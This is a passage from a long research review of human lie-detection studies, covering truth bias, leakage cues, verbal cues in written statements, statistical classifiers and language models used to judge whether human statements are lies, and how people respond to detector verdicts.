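A few people could be excellent at detecting lies even if the average is 54%. But the tests are short, so a few people will look excellent in any single study. If 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, and all had the same 54% chance of getting each one right, on average about one judge would get 13 or more right (at least 81%) by luck alone.

Bond and DePaulo's second meta-analysis, published in 2008, examined individual differences across 247 samples. Hartwig and Bond summarise it as finding that people barely differ in their ability to detect deceit. Someone who scores 81% on a short test will probably do much worse on the next one.

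Professionals have little advantage either. The 2006 review included 2,842 people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 comparisons where professionals and other people judged the same messages, the professionals did very slightly worse, by an amount well within chance. Across all the studies, professionals averaged 54.5% correct and everybody else 53.3%, but this gap disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Professionals tended to be more suspicious, believing 52% of the messages, compared with 56% for other people.

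Levine (2018), writing in the *International Journal of Communication*, describes an industry that sells training in deception cues, much of it based on the supposed secrets of body language. Training experiments have produced small improvements or none. Hartwig and Bond think this is because people already rely on roughly the right cues, so telling them about those cues can't add much. In one experiment, judges improved slightly whether they were taught real cues or bogus ones, so the training may simply have made them try harder.

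Hartwig and Bond recommend changing the task so that liars behave more differently from honest people. In one experiment, an interviewer asked people to tell their story in reverse order. This made lies easier to detect, presumably because liars were already working harder than honest people.

In another experiment, all the participants touched a briefcase, and the liars then stole a wallet from it. If the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, both groups offered innocent explanations, and observers could not tell them apart. If the interviewer instead asked whether they had touched a briefcase, without mentioning the fingerprints, many liars denied having been near it, which contradicted the evidence. Methods like these can work well, but the receiver has to ask questions, and this one also requires some independent knowledge of the facts. A person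 reading a single message cannot ask questions and has no such knowledge.

### Truth bias and the share of lies in the test

The judges in these experiments classified about 56% of messages as true, although in most of the tests only half were. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around this tendency (Levine, 2014). According to the theory, people normally presume that what others tell them is basically honest, without weighing each statement and deciding to believe it. A woman whose colleague says that a meeting has moved to three o'clock will usually turn up at three without considering whether he might be lying.

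Levine regards this presumption of honesty as highly adaptive because it lets people communicate efficiently. His position conflicts somewhat with the view of receivers as wary mind-readers, but both can be true if people trust others until they have a reason to be vigilant. Bond and DePaulo add that experiments may understate the bias, since asking judges whether a statement is a lie raises a possibility they might never have considered.

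One result of truth bias is that people are better at recognising truths than lies, which Levine, on his own website, calls the veracity effect. It follows that their overall accuracy depends on the mixture of messages they receive. With the average rates from the 2006 review,

accuracy = 61% × share of truths + 47% × share of lies.

Experimenters seldom notice this dependence because they almost always use the same mixture of lies and truths. In 343 of the 384 samples that Bond and DePaulo collected, exactly half of the messages were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data using truth-default theory and focuses on what this even split implies.

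The arithmetic for other mixtures looks like this, again assuming that judges do not become more or less suspicious as the mixture changes.

| Share of messages that are lies | Average judge's accuracy | Accuracy of believing everything | Chance that a message called a lie is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% | 92% |

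The figure in the bottom right corner is high because 90% of those messages were lies, not because the judge was skilled. When lies are rare, somebody who believes everything will be right far more often than the average judge in an experiment. This gives some support to Levine's claim that believing people by default is useful. It also makes "bias" an odd word for that default, because judges who doubt four honest statements in ten would be much too suspicious when most statements are honest. But a simple count of errors gives every mistake the same weight, even though a person who is right to believe 99 honest emails can lose his savings by believing one fraudulent request for a bank transfer.

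It is also unclear whether the truth bias comes from a default. Some researchers have explained it as a by-product of quick, shallow thinking. In the experiments reported in *The Source of the Truth Bias*, the bias declined as people made their judgments, but the decline did not depend on how much time they had to think. A fourth experiment suggested instead that people believe a statement when it seems self-consistent. If so, readers may be inclined to trust any message that seems consistent, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

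The bias toward judging messages honest can also disappear. In other research, judges who watched silent video of people with a strong motive to be believed classified only 47% of them as truthful. Levine notes that in his own research, people have always judged more than half of the messages honest.

### Lies that matter to the liar

Perhaps the most common objection to this work is that the lies are trivial. A student who lies about her opinion of a film because a researcher asked her to has no reason to feel guilty and nothing to fear if the judge detects the lie. Ekman has argued that leakage should appear when the stakes are high and the emotions strong, and most experiments don't create those conditions.

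DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to deception were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when the motive concerned their identity rather than money. A student who believes that good liars make good lawyers might therefore show stronger cues than one who could win ten dollars.

Judges are only slightly better at telling lies from truths when the sender is motivated. In experiments that varied the sender's motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that motivation made lies easier to distinguish from truths by 0.17, on the scale where 0.1 is very roughly one percentage point. When they compared different studies, they found no advantage, with accuracy at 53.9% for motivated senders and 53.4% for unmotivated ones. The experiments are the better guide, because studies that differ in motivation usually differ in other ways too, but even the experiments suggest an improvement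 of only a point or two.

A likely reason is that high stakes make honest people nervous too. Bond and DePaulo found that motivated senders looked less truthful on video whether or not they were lying, but did not sound less truthful. DePaulo had earlier proposed that trying to be convincing makes liars easier to detect, except when the judge has only a transcript. On that view, raising the stakes should do little to help a reader detect lies.

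Researchers have also studied more serious deception, including lies by murderers and by suspects under interrogation. According to Bond and DePaulo, accuracy in such studies has stayed within a few points of 50%. Other experimenters have tempted people into lying on their own initiative. In *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment*, 243 people played a trivia game with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and encouraged them to cheat. Professionals then interviewed the players, face to face or by video, and their overall accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%. They were considerably better at getting confessions, which came from 58% of those who lied with the experimenter's approval and 79% of those who lied without it.

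These results don't rule out strong leakage in a few extreme situations, which researchers cannot ethically create and in which they often can't establish who was lying. But a fair number of studies have tested the claim that ordinary people would be good at telling lies from truths if the lies mattered, and so far the results have not supported it.

Bond and DePaulo have a different reservation about the experiments, which seems more serious. Judges have to decide on the spot, usually without knowing what the sender stands to gain or being able to find out more. Researchers also instruct everyone to lie, including people who hardly ever would, so judges can't use the fact that some people lie much more than others. Outside the laboratory, a buyer who doubts a seller's account of a used car can ask why he is selling it, look up its repair history and wait a week before paying.

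## Indirect measures, and how lies are found out in daily life

Asking people whether somebody is lying may be a poor way to learn what they have noticed. A woman might feel uneasy after talking to a salesman and never call him back, yet tell an experimenter that he seemed honest. If reactions like hers track lying better than explicit verdicts do, people notice more leakage than the 54% average suggests.

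### Reactions to a liar's face

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, tested this idea with a staged theft. Half of their "suspects" took a $100 bill from a bookshelf, and all of them denied it to an interviewer. Suspects who passed as honest could keep the money, according to Live Science's *Surprise! The Subconscious Mind Is Super Lie Detector*. In the first of two experiments, 72 students watched 90-second videos drawn from interviews with 12 suspects. The students' explicit verdicts were slightly worse than guessing, at 43% correct for lies and 48% for truths, according to the psychology site PsyBlog.

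The researchers also measured reactions indirectly. In the second experiment, participants watched one suspect lie and another tell the truth, then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into the categories "lie" and "truth". Just before each word, a photograph of one of the suspects flashed too briefly for them to notice. Participants sorted "deceitful" faster after the liar's face and "honest" faster after the honest suspect's face. The researchers concluded that people detect lies more accurately without conscious deliberation than with it.

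*Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (Franz and von Luxburg, 2014), a reanalysis, undermines that conclusion. Participants were on average only 4.4 milliseconds faster when the face and the word matched, while one person's reaction times typically had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds. The effect size (d) for a single reaction is therefore about 0.03, so a judge who made perfect use of that reaction time would be right 50.6% of the time.

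Franz and von Luxburg got the same figure from the data by splitting each participant's reaction times at the median and treating the faster half as matches, which classified 50.6% of trials correctly. A classifier trained on half the trials and tested on the rest scored 49.3%. Picking the best cut-off for each participant in hindsight raised accuracy to only 53.7%. The explicit verdicts in this experiment were 49.6% correct, so they were about as uninformative as the reaction times.

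A difference of 4.4 milliseconds can still be statistically significant, because averaging many reactions from 66 people reduces the uncertainty about the mean to about 2 milliseconds. More participants would reduce that uncertainty further without making any single reaction more informative. Franz and von Luxburg also tried combining trials, since averaging one person's reactions to a suspect might reveal more than a single reaction. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, the reactions to liars and truth-tellers still overlapped too heavily for good classification. The original researchers declined the journal's invitation to submit a rebuttal.

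Levine and Bond had already objected that the indirect measures looked good mainly because the explicit verdicts were unusually inaccurate. The original researchers replied that a fair comparison needs the same judges and the same videos for both methods, which their study had. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only a claim about relative accuracy. Franz and von Luxburg found no advantage for the indirect measure once they expressed both as accuracy on single cases.

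In related work, Reinhard and colleagues reported in 2013 that people judged lies more accurately if a distraction kept them from deliberating between watching a video and giving a verdict. *Unconscious processes improve lie detection*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, in which Moi and Shanks (2015) ran two experiments with 226 people in total and found no significant difference.

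Some process in the brain may still respond slightly to lies. Mind Hacks' *Does the unconscious know when you're being lied to?* (2014) argues that this would not mean people "knew" who was lying, because they could not use the information to judge correctly.

### Registering a lie without accusing anyone

People might, however, act on such information even if they don't use it to judge whether someone is lying. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, suggest why. Anyone who calls another person a liar may be wrong, and risks losing a friend or looking quick to condemn. Believing a lie can also do harm. They propose a "tipping point framework", in which people register lies unconsciously as threats and become aware of them mostly when being deceived would do more harm than showing distrust. Until then, a vague unease leads them to avoid the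 liar.

Some evidence fits the idea that people can sense a lie without consciously recognizing it. In one experiment, people felt less comfortable and more suspicious after talking to a friend whom the researchers had told to lie, although their explicit judgments about whether the friend was lying were no better than chance. In bargaining games, people whose partners had deceived them were less interested in dealing with those partners again, even though they did not know about the lie. But a partner who lies to get more money may also offer a worse deal, which people could resent without sensing any dishonesty.

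Other experiments changed the consequences of accusing someone or of being fooled. Groups who discussed a set of statements reached 60% accuracy, compared with 54% when the researchers combined individual verdicts statistically. People reminded of their own death and of the importance of honesty caught 58% of the lies, while people reminded only of the importance of honesty caught 49%.

The second result is hard to interpret, because somebody who becomes more suspicious of everyone will also catch more lies. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney acknowledge that changing what people stand to lose probably changes their bias as well as their accuracy, and they ask for research on both. Their article lists 36 example hypotheses, including that people would detect lies better with a gun pointed at them, but cites related tests for only eight.

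Signal detection theory raises a further problem for the framework. If people recognised lies but were reluctant to say so, they would make few accusations, and most of those would be correct. In the standard experiment, where half the messages are lies, only about 55% of accusations are correct, so simple reluctance cannot explain the result. The framework therefore has to assume that people cannot access the information at all, even when they are watching a stranger on video and could make an accusation without consequences. That could be true, but the reaction times are not good evidence for it.

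### Strangers predicting each other's choices

Krebs and Dawkins defined mind-reading as predicting behaviour, so a fairer test may be to ask people what somebody will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used this game in 1993 to test the premise of Frank's commitment argument, that strangers can recognise trustworthy people. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing the game would follow. Each then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what those two would do. If both players cooperated, each received $2, and if both defected, each received $1. If only one defected, the defector received $3 and the cooperator received nothing. Anyone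 planning to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative. The participants' predictions were better than chance.

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and pools them with the original and two other replications. It measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicted cooperation from someone who cooperated, divided by the odds that a player predicted it from someone who defected. A ratio of 1 means the predictions were no better than chance. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

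If half the players cooperate and people are equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, an odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to about 60% accuracy, with a confidence interval from about 54% to 65%. That is probably better than lie detection in the standard experiment, although the bottom of the interval is about the same.

The raw percentages can mislead when most players cooperate. In one study by Sparks and colleagues, players who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time, which was below the 74.5% expected by chance. Chance accuracy was presumably that high because most of them both cooperated and expected cooperation.

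The results also varied more than chance would explain. In the first of the three new studies, people could not predict each other's choices at all (odds ratio 0.90), while the other two studies gave ratios of 2.19 and 4.00. The first study had the largest groups, of three or four people, so each pair may have had less opportunity to talk. This explanation is a guess, because the analysis included only six studies.

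None of this shows that demeanour gave the defectors away, because the players could also listen to what others said about the coming game, including promises that nobody could enforce. Sparks and colleagues excluded players who openly promised to defect, since every known partner of such a player correctly predicted defection. This makes their estimate more conservative, but it leaves in everything else that people said. A reader with only a transcript could still notice a half-hearted promise or an argument that only a fool would cooperate.

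Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, removed most of that verbal information. Their participants chatted without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and afterwards predicted each other's choices no better than chance. Four gestures that other researchers had proposed as signs of defection, including crossed arms and touching the face, did not predict who would defect either. If untrustworthy people had a generally recognisable manner, it should have shown in these conversations. But participants who did not know about the game had not yet formed an intention to cheat in it, so they had none to reveal. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to announce the game first, then give some partners the full conversation and others only a transcript.

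Faces can affect cooperation without revealing anybody's plans. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026) had participants play a social dilemma game repeatedly, with some seeing their partner's expressions on an avatar. Seeing the expressions helped pairs return to cooperation after a defection. This result fits Fridlund's view of facial displays as tools for negotiation at least as well as it fits the idea that faces leak intentions.

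### How people find out about real lies

In experiments, judges usually have to decide at once. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had been told and explain how they had found out. Only 2.4% said they had relied on the liar's words or manner alone, and 11.3% said these had played at least some part. About 62% cited other kinds of evidence, such as information from third parties, physical evidence, confessions and conflicts with what they already knew.

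A later survey used the same question and got a similar pattern. These were the answers from the 75 students who described discovering a lie:

| How they discovered the lie | Share |
|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37% |
| Information from a third party | 36% |
| Confession, prompted or unprompted | 15% |
| Conflict with prior knowledge | 7% |
| Combination of methods | 4% |
| The liar's behaviour at the time | 1% |

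However, the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the same researchers asked another 83 students how they had come to suspect a lie, 43% mentioned the person's behaviour. In a second study, behaviour made up 38% of the clues people mentioned for suspected lies and 14% for discovered ones. Asking how somebody "found out" invites an answer about proof. A friend's blush is not proof, but it might be the reason someone asked a third party where the friend had been the night before.

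Memory limits both surveys. People can't report lies they never discovered, and may forget small ones they saw through immediately. Anyone who has since learned the truth may also remember the liar as shifty when he was composed. Above all, some of the 43% may have been right to trust their suspicions, but the surveys didn't record how often the same people suspected someone who was telling the truth. The surveys are therefore good evidence of what people regard as proof, but much weaker evidence of how well behaviour works as a warning.

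Vrij (2004) reports some evidence that judges do better with a stranger if they have first watched that person tell the truth, but no real support for the idea that people detect lies more easily in friends or lovers, whose normal behavior they know. One proposed explanation is that as people become closer, they grow more confident that they could spot a lie and more inclined to believe each other.

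### Judging what people say against what is known

For Levine, the 2002 survey was a turning point. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes his conclusion that accurate lie detection depends mainly on evidence, motives and confessions. He recommends asking whether a claim fits what is known about the situation and whether the speaker has a reason to lie about it. For example, if an employee says he missed a morning meeting because his train was cancelled, his manager will learn little from his eyes, but she may know that the trains ran normally if she takes the same line.

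Experimenters usually remove this kind of knowledge by choosing strangers and unfamiliar topics. Levine cites a 2001 study in which students judged interviews with close to chance accuracy, but were 69% accurate when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. For an unbiased judge, 69% corresponds to a d′ of about 1, roughly five times the sensitivity in the standard experiment. This is one study of students, so the exact figure may not apply to other people or other kinds of lie. But the gain was far larger than judges got from training, professional experience or watching highly motivated liars.

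A listener who lacks the relevant knowledge can try to get it by asking diagnostic questions, which honest and dishonest people are likely to answer differently. "Are you sure?" is a poor one, because both will say yes. Asking which station the train was cancelled at is better, because the manager can check the answer. The interviewer who asked about a briefcase before revealing the fingerprints on it used the same principle. Levine also warns that bad questioning can make honest people nervous, which a listener might mistake for a sign of guilt.

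Questions can also lead to confessions. The professionals in the trivia-game experiment were much better at getting confessions than at telling lies from truths. A true confession is much stronger evidence than an interviewer's impression.

### How much people relied on leakage

Even before language models, people seem to have established that somebody had lied mostly through records, other people and admissions, and not much through involuntary cues. Those sources all remain available when a claim arrives in writing. People may have depended more on involuntary cues when deciding whether to investigate, and in one-off dealings with strangers, where there was nothing to check. Even with strangers, some of the useful information probably came from what they said.

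Leakage is a weak guide to what deserves investigating, since an average laboratory judge's suspicion barely raises the chance that a message is a lie. If a tenant falsely says he has paid the rent, and his landlord asks for a receipt because the tenant's voice shook, the landlord catches the lie partly by luck. If he asked every tenant whose rent was missing for a receipt, he would catch this lie in any medium, though he would annoy the tenants who had paid.

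## Cues to deceit in statements that people write

Without the sender's face, voice and posture, the reader of a typed message still has the wording, the details and any contradictions with earlier messages. In a chat, the reader can also see how long each reply took, and some apps show when the other person is typing or has edited a sent message. The reader can't see what the sender deleted or reworded before sending, although the company that runs the app could record it.

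In laboratory studies, people tell truths from lies almost as accurately when they read a transcript as when they watch and hear the speaker. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) likewise found that the format of a statement did not significantly affect accuracy. Participants with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognising truths, but no better at identifying lies.

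Timing is a possible cue in typed exchanges. *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (Loconte, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 114 studies of reaction times in computer tasks, in which liars took longer to respond than honest people. Other researchers have found traces of lying in the way people use a mouse or a keyboard. Unexpected questions seem to make lies easier to detect. Someone using a false identity has probably memorised a date of birth, but may have to work out the matching star sign. *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that used such questions and reported accuracies between 80% and 95%.

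In tests like these, people sit at a computer and answer at once, so even a short delay can be informative. A friend who takes four minutes to answer a text may be inventing an excuse or getting off a bus. Records of timing and typing might help a bank that questions applicants on its own website, but they are much less useful to someone reading a message.

### Why a written lie might differ from a true account

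Suppose two people write to an insurer to report a stolen bicycle. The first writes:

> I locked it to the railings outside the Mill Street library at about ten past six, because the rack was full. It was pouring, so I ran in. When I came out with Priya at seven, the lock was lying in a puddle, cut through.

The second writes:

> The bike was locked up outside as usual. Somebody must have taken it during the evening, because it was gone later on. It was a horrible thing to happen.

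Most readers would probably find the first statement more believable. Four theories of verbal cues offer different reasons for agreeing with them.

Reality monitoring, which Johnson and Raye set out in 1981, began as a theory of how people distinguish memories of real events from things they imagined. A true account can draw on what the person saw, heard and felt, so it should be rich in sensations, places and times, while an invented account comes from thinking and should contain more reasoning. Researchers usually score a statement on eight criteria and treat only reasoning as a sign of lying. The first claimant mentions the rain, the railings and the puddle, while the second infers that somebody "must have" taken the bicycle.

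According to the cognitive load theory, lying takes effort because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and remember what really happened. Lies should therefore be shorter and simpler, with fewer words that mark distinctions, such as "but", "except" and "without". The theory fits a live interview better than a letter, because a letter-writer has plenty of time to work on each sentence.

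According to the distancing theory, liars avoid associating themselves with a false story. The second claimant writes that the bicycle "was locked up" without saying who locked it.

The verifiability approach of Nahari and colleagues assumes that a liar knows details make a story credible, but also that an investigator may check them, so he leaves out the ones that can be checked. The first claimant names a witness and a library that may have cameras. The theory applies even if the insurer contacts neither, since it concerns only whether the details could be checked.

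Only some of these cues would count as leakage. A liar may not notice how rarely he writes "I", but he leaves out witnesses on purpose. He could name one, but the insurer might then phone her, whether he or a language model wrote the message.

The cues in this example could also easily mislead a reader. An honest person who dislikes writing, or who noticed little that evening, could have sent the second statement, and a liar could have sent the first by describing a different evening, when he really did lock his bicycle outside the library.

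### What single cues and checklists are worth

In 2015, Hauch and colleagues combined 44 studies in which computers had measured a total of 79 verbal cues. According to Loconte's summary, liars' language showed signs of greater cognitive load and more distance from events, and had fewer words for sensations. Three of the four theories therefore seem to predict the direction of the differences correctly, but the differences are small. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), Loconte, Festor and colleagues put the effect of single cues in this work at 0.26 (on a scale almost identical to d), which would let a judge classify about 55% of statements correctly.

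Verifiable detail is a somewhat better cue, with an effect size of 0.49, or about 60% accuracy. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) examines a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons between liars and honest people. Honest people gave more verifiable details, as the theory predicts. Its originators had also expected liars to compensate with more unverifiable details, but liars did not. Most of the studies were too small to be reliable, and the originators co-authored many of those with the largest effects. Nobody had yet shown that the method works outside the laboratory.

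Combining cues ought to make lies easier to detect, but figures from supporters of one such method give reason for caution. Criteria-based content analysis, a checklist that courts in many countries accept, includes features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Brennen and Magnussen report that, even on an optimistic estimate of its power, a threshold that caught 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements as lies, while one that misclassified only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Both pairs of figures correspond to a d′ of about 1, or 69% accuracy for an unbiased judge.

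People who use the checklist may not achieve even that. Many studies calculate how well the best statistical combination of the scores separates lies from truths, rather than how well a person using the checklist does. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that this inflates accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Correcting for it would reduce a typical 70% to 58%.

In nine experiments, Verschuere and colleagues (2023) tested a much simpler method, in which people judged how detailed a statement was instead of whether it was true. Average accuracy rose to 70%, according to Loconte. If this result holds up, it is a large improvement for a method that requires no software and hardly any training. The method may work because it stops people from combining a fairly good cue with worse ones.

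Someone who judges a whole series of statements can learn what counts as detailed in that series. Brennen and Magnussen had already raised this objection to other research, and it may apply here too. They compare judging a statement to being asked whether a piece of string is long, which depends on the other pieces. An insurer can compare a new claim with thousands of old ones, but a person who gets a single message from a stranger has nothing to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen recommend testing each judge on only one statement, or analysing only each judge's first decision.

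### Programs that learn from labelled lies

Researchers can give a program, called a classifier, statements labelled true or false and let it find the features that best separate them, instead of choosing the cues in advance. The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues covers 25 years of this work and pools 3,653 classifiers, trained and tested on 97 datasets. Their average accuracy, adjusted to an even split of lies and truths, was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

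An accuracy of 74.4% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, compared with roughly 0.2 for unaided people. On this evidence, written and transcribed statements contain more information about lying than human readers use. Where lies are rare, however, most of the classifier's accusations would still be wrong. If 100 messages in 1,000 were lies, and the classifier were 74.4% accurate on lies and truths alike, about 24% of its accusations would be correct, compared with about 12% for an average human judge.

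In their interview study, Loconte and colleagues tested people and programs on the same transcripts of 62 interviews with Italians about a holiday, which 30 of the speakers had invented. The transcripts kept the speakers' hesitations and false starts, so readers had some cues missing from a typed message. About 120 untrained readers were still right only 54% to 55% of the time on average. Another 36 people with some background in forensic psychology, about half of them students, watched a lesson on reality monitoring and scored the transcripts on its eight criteria. They were right 59.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing or than the untrained readers' result.

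If the trained readers had scored the criteria well but combined them badly, a program using their scores should have done much better than the readers. The best such program the researchers tried reached 57.9%, which suggests that the criteria carried little information about these interviews. Adding measures of length and complexity, which the cognitive load theory treats as cues, raised the best result to 69.4%. A program that could select from a much wider range of linguistic features reached 77.3%.

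The programs that used reality monitoring and cognitive load cues did worse on the answers to the interviewer's unexpected questions (60.8% at best) than on the free account that came before them (69.4%). This result fits the cognitive load theory badly, because the unexpected questions should have strained the liars most.

The figure of 77.3% is also quite uncertain. The researchers gave the same wide range of features to four types of program, and 77.3% was the highest result, while the lowest was 53.5%. With only 62 transcripts, the margin of error from chance is roughly 10 percentage points in either direction.

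### Why the averages may flatter

Many of the classifiers in the meta-analysis were trained on the same few collections of statements. About a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used the most popular collection, a set of hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues published in 2011. Programs do very well on these reviews, and one neural network scored 94%. But the genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, while the fake ones came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A program can therefore do well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart, much as a detector can succeed on cues to origin alone.

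The labels can also be wrong. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could check, such as descriptions of a video. In another 26%, researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the impressions of human raters. A program trained on such impressions learns to predict which statements people will suspect, and its accuracy measures how well it predicts this.

Most researchers also test a classifier on statements held out from the collection it learned from. Only 24% of the classifiers were tested on a separate dataset, and these were on average 4.7 percentage points less accurate than the others, after adjustment for other differences. The adjustment behind this seemingly modest loss deserves some suspicion, because the same statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing, for datasets with the least reliable labels. Loconte and colleagues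 warn that almost all of those datasets came from online sources, so the model cannot fully separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of the source.

Individual tests on new topics have gone much worse. Loconte trained FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It reached 79.3% accuracy on statements from the collections it had trained on, but fell to chance on a collection it had not seen. Loconte concludes that no universal rule for recognising deception exists, but the test shows only that one program did not find such a rule in three collections. Still, a reader who gets an unusual claim from a stranger is in much the same position as the program was with the new collection.

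The lies in these collections are also easier to detect than many real ones. Nearly two-thirds of the reports in the meta-analysis covered complete fabrications. People more often mix false details into a true account, for example by describing a real car accident and exaggerating the damage. Loconte collected 2,088 truthful and deceptive statements in which such embedded lies were marked. A version of the language model Llama 3 trained for the task performed best, identifying the deceptive statements with 64% accuracy.

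Better software has made little difference. In the meta-analysis, methods that represent the meaning of words in context were only 1.5 percentage points more accurate than simple counts and other surface features. Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because checklists and special interviewing methods also end up in that range. However, these methods have different flaws, and some of the estimates are probably inflated, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence. If the ceiling is real, it could be due more to the data than to any limit on what lies reveal. Loconte and colleagues make this argument and call for larger, more varied datasets with verifiable labels.

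### Language models as judges of human lies

A language model without special training can also judge a statement when asked whether it is true. In the meta-analysis, this approach did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical classifiers. That comparison includes few studies of models used this way, and the search for studies ended in March 2025.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judge 700 statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game. In each run, they gave the model the core principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs they also supplied relevant passages from that theory's main publications. This produced 39,200 judgements.

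The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. They judged 58.3% of the statements true, also close to the human figure. The passages did not affect accuracy.

The choice of theory had much more effect on how suspicious the models were than on how often they were right:

| | Lowest theory | Highest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.9% | 58.8% |
| Share of statements judged true | 32.2% | 88.1% |

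Models that followed the verifiability approach judged only about a third of the statements true, while those that followed Levine's truth-default theory judged almost all of them true. Levine took no part in setting up the theories or analysing the results. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule to use when they lacked evidence, but no new evidence. The most accurate theory held that honest accounts have more details and complications. Ekman's theory of leakage was among the least accurate, understandably, since most of the behaviour it describes does not appear in a transcript.

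Earlier tests produced less uniform results. In 2024, Markowitz and Hancock found that three chatbots judged nearly every statement true, even when given instructions meant to make them suspicious. In a 2025 study of videos, Markowitz and Levine found that one of Google's Gemini models tended to judge people truthful when they described their friends but deceptive when they denied cheating. Telling a model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference. A model's judgments of honesty seem to depend on the kind of situation a statement comes from, as a person's might.

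Also in 2025, Miah and colleagues reported that language models such as GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance at detecting deceit in hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but reached nearly 80% on testimony from real trials. This is the most impressive result for a language model at detecting deceit, but it is hard to interpret because researchers generally have to infer who lied from the outcome of the trial, and the large amounts of internet text used to train a model may include reports of the same cases.

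More capable models might do better. In the 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 both date from 2024. Examples also seem to help, since the models in Miah and colleagues' study did better after seeing labelled truths and lies. But this work gives little reason to expect that an ordinary chatbot can tell whether a particular message is a lie.

### What people do with an automatic verdict

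Even a good lie detector helps only if people use its results well. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Writers earned £2 if a later reader believed their false statement. The researchers trained a detector on the usable statements and recruited 2,040 judges, who earned 50 pence for a correct verdict. Each judge read only one statement, so they could not learn from a series.

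Judges without the detector were right 46.5% of the time, which was no better than guessing. They called only 19% of the statements lies, although they knew that half were. They also knew that an accusation could cost the writer money, so some may have given the writer the benefit of the doubt.

The detector was 66.9% accurate. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements. If only one message in ten were a lie, about 16% of the messages it flagged would be lies, only slightly more than the 12% for an average human judge.

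When judges could buy the detector's verdict for 5 pence, 31% asked for it, and most of these followed it. They were more willing to accuse on the detector's recommendation than judges who received the verdict without asking. Judges who asked but were told that the verdict was unavailable did not accuse significantly more often, so asking was not itself a sign of unusual suspicion. Von Schenk and colleagues expect that a widely available detector would lead people to accuse each other more. With a detector this inaccurate, many of the additional accusations would be against honest people.

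Other people reject verdicts they should accept. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2026) showed 373 people short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, each with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector. The researchers knew which accounts were lies, so they could set the detector to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and they told participants how accurate it was. A slider showed each verdict and the detector's confidence, and participants gave their own answers on an identical slider.

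The more accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90. Participants who saw its verdicts achieved 0.76, although they could have matched it by copying every verdict. Participants with the poor detector achieved 0.57, which was not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54. The verdicts evidently influenced people, but when participants departed from those of the more accurate detector, they usually made the result worse.

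Participants resisted a detector most when it called an account a lie, moving the answer towards "true" by an average of 19 points on a 100-point scale. When it called an account true, they moved the answer only 5 points towards "lie". They also departed furthest from the most confident accusations. Some of this is arithmetic, because a person who ignores the detector and answers near the middle of the scale will be furthest from the most extreme verdicts. Truth bias could explain much of the difference between accusations and verdicts of "true".

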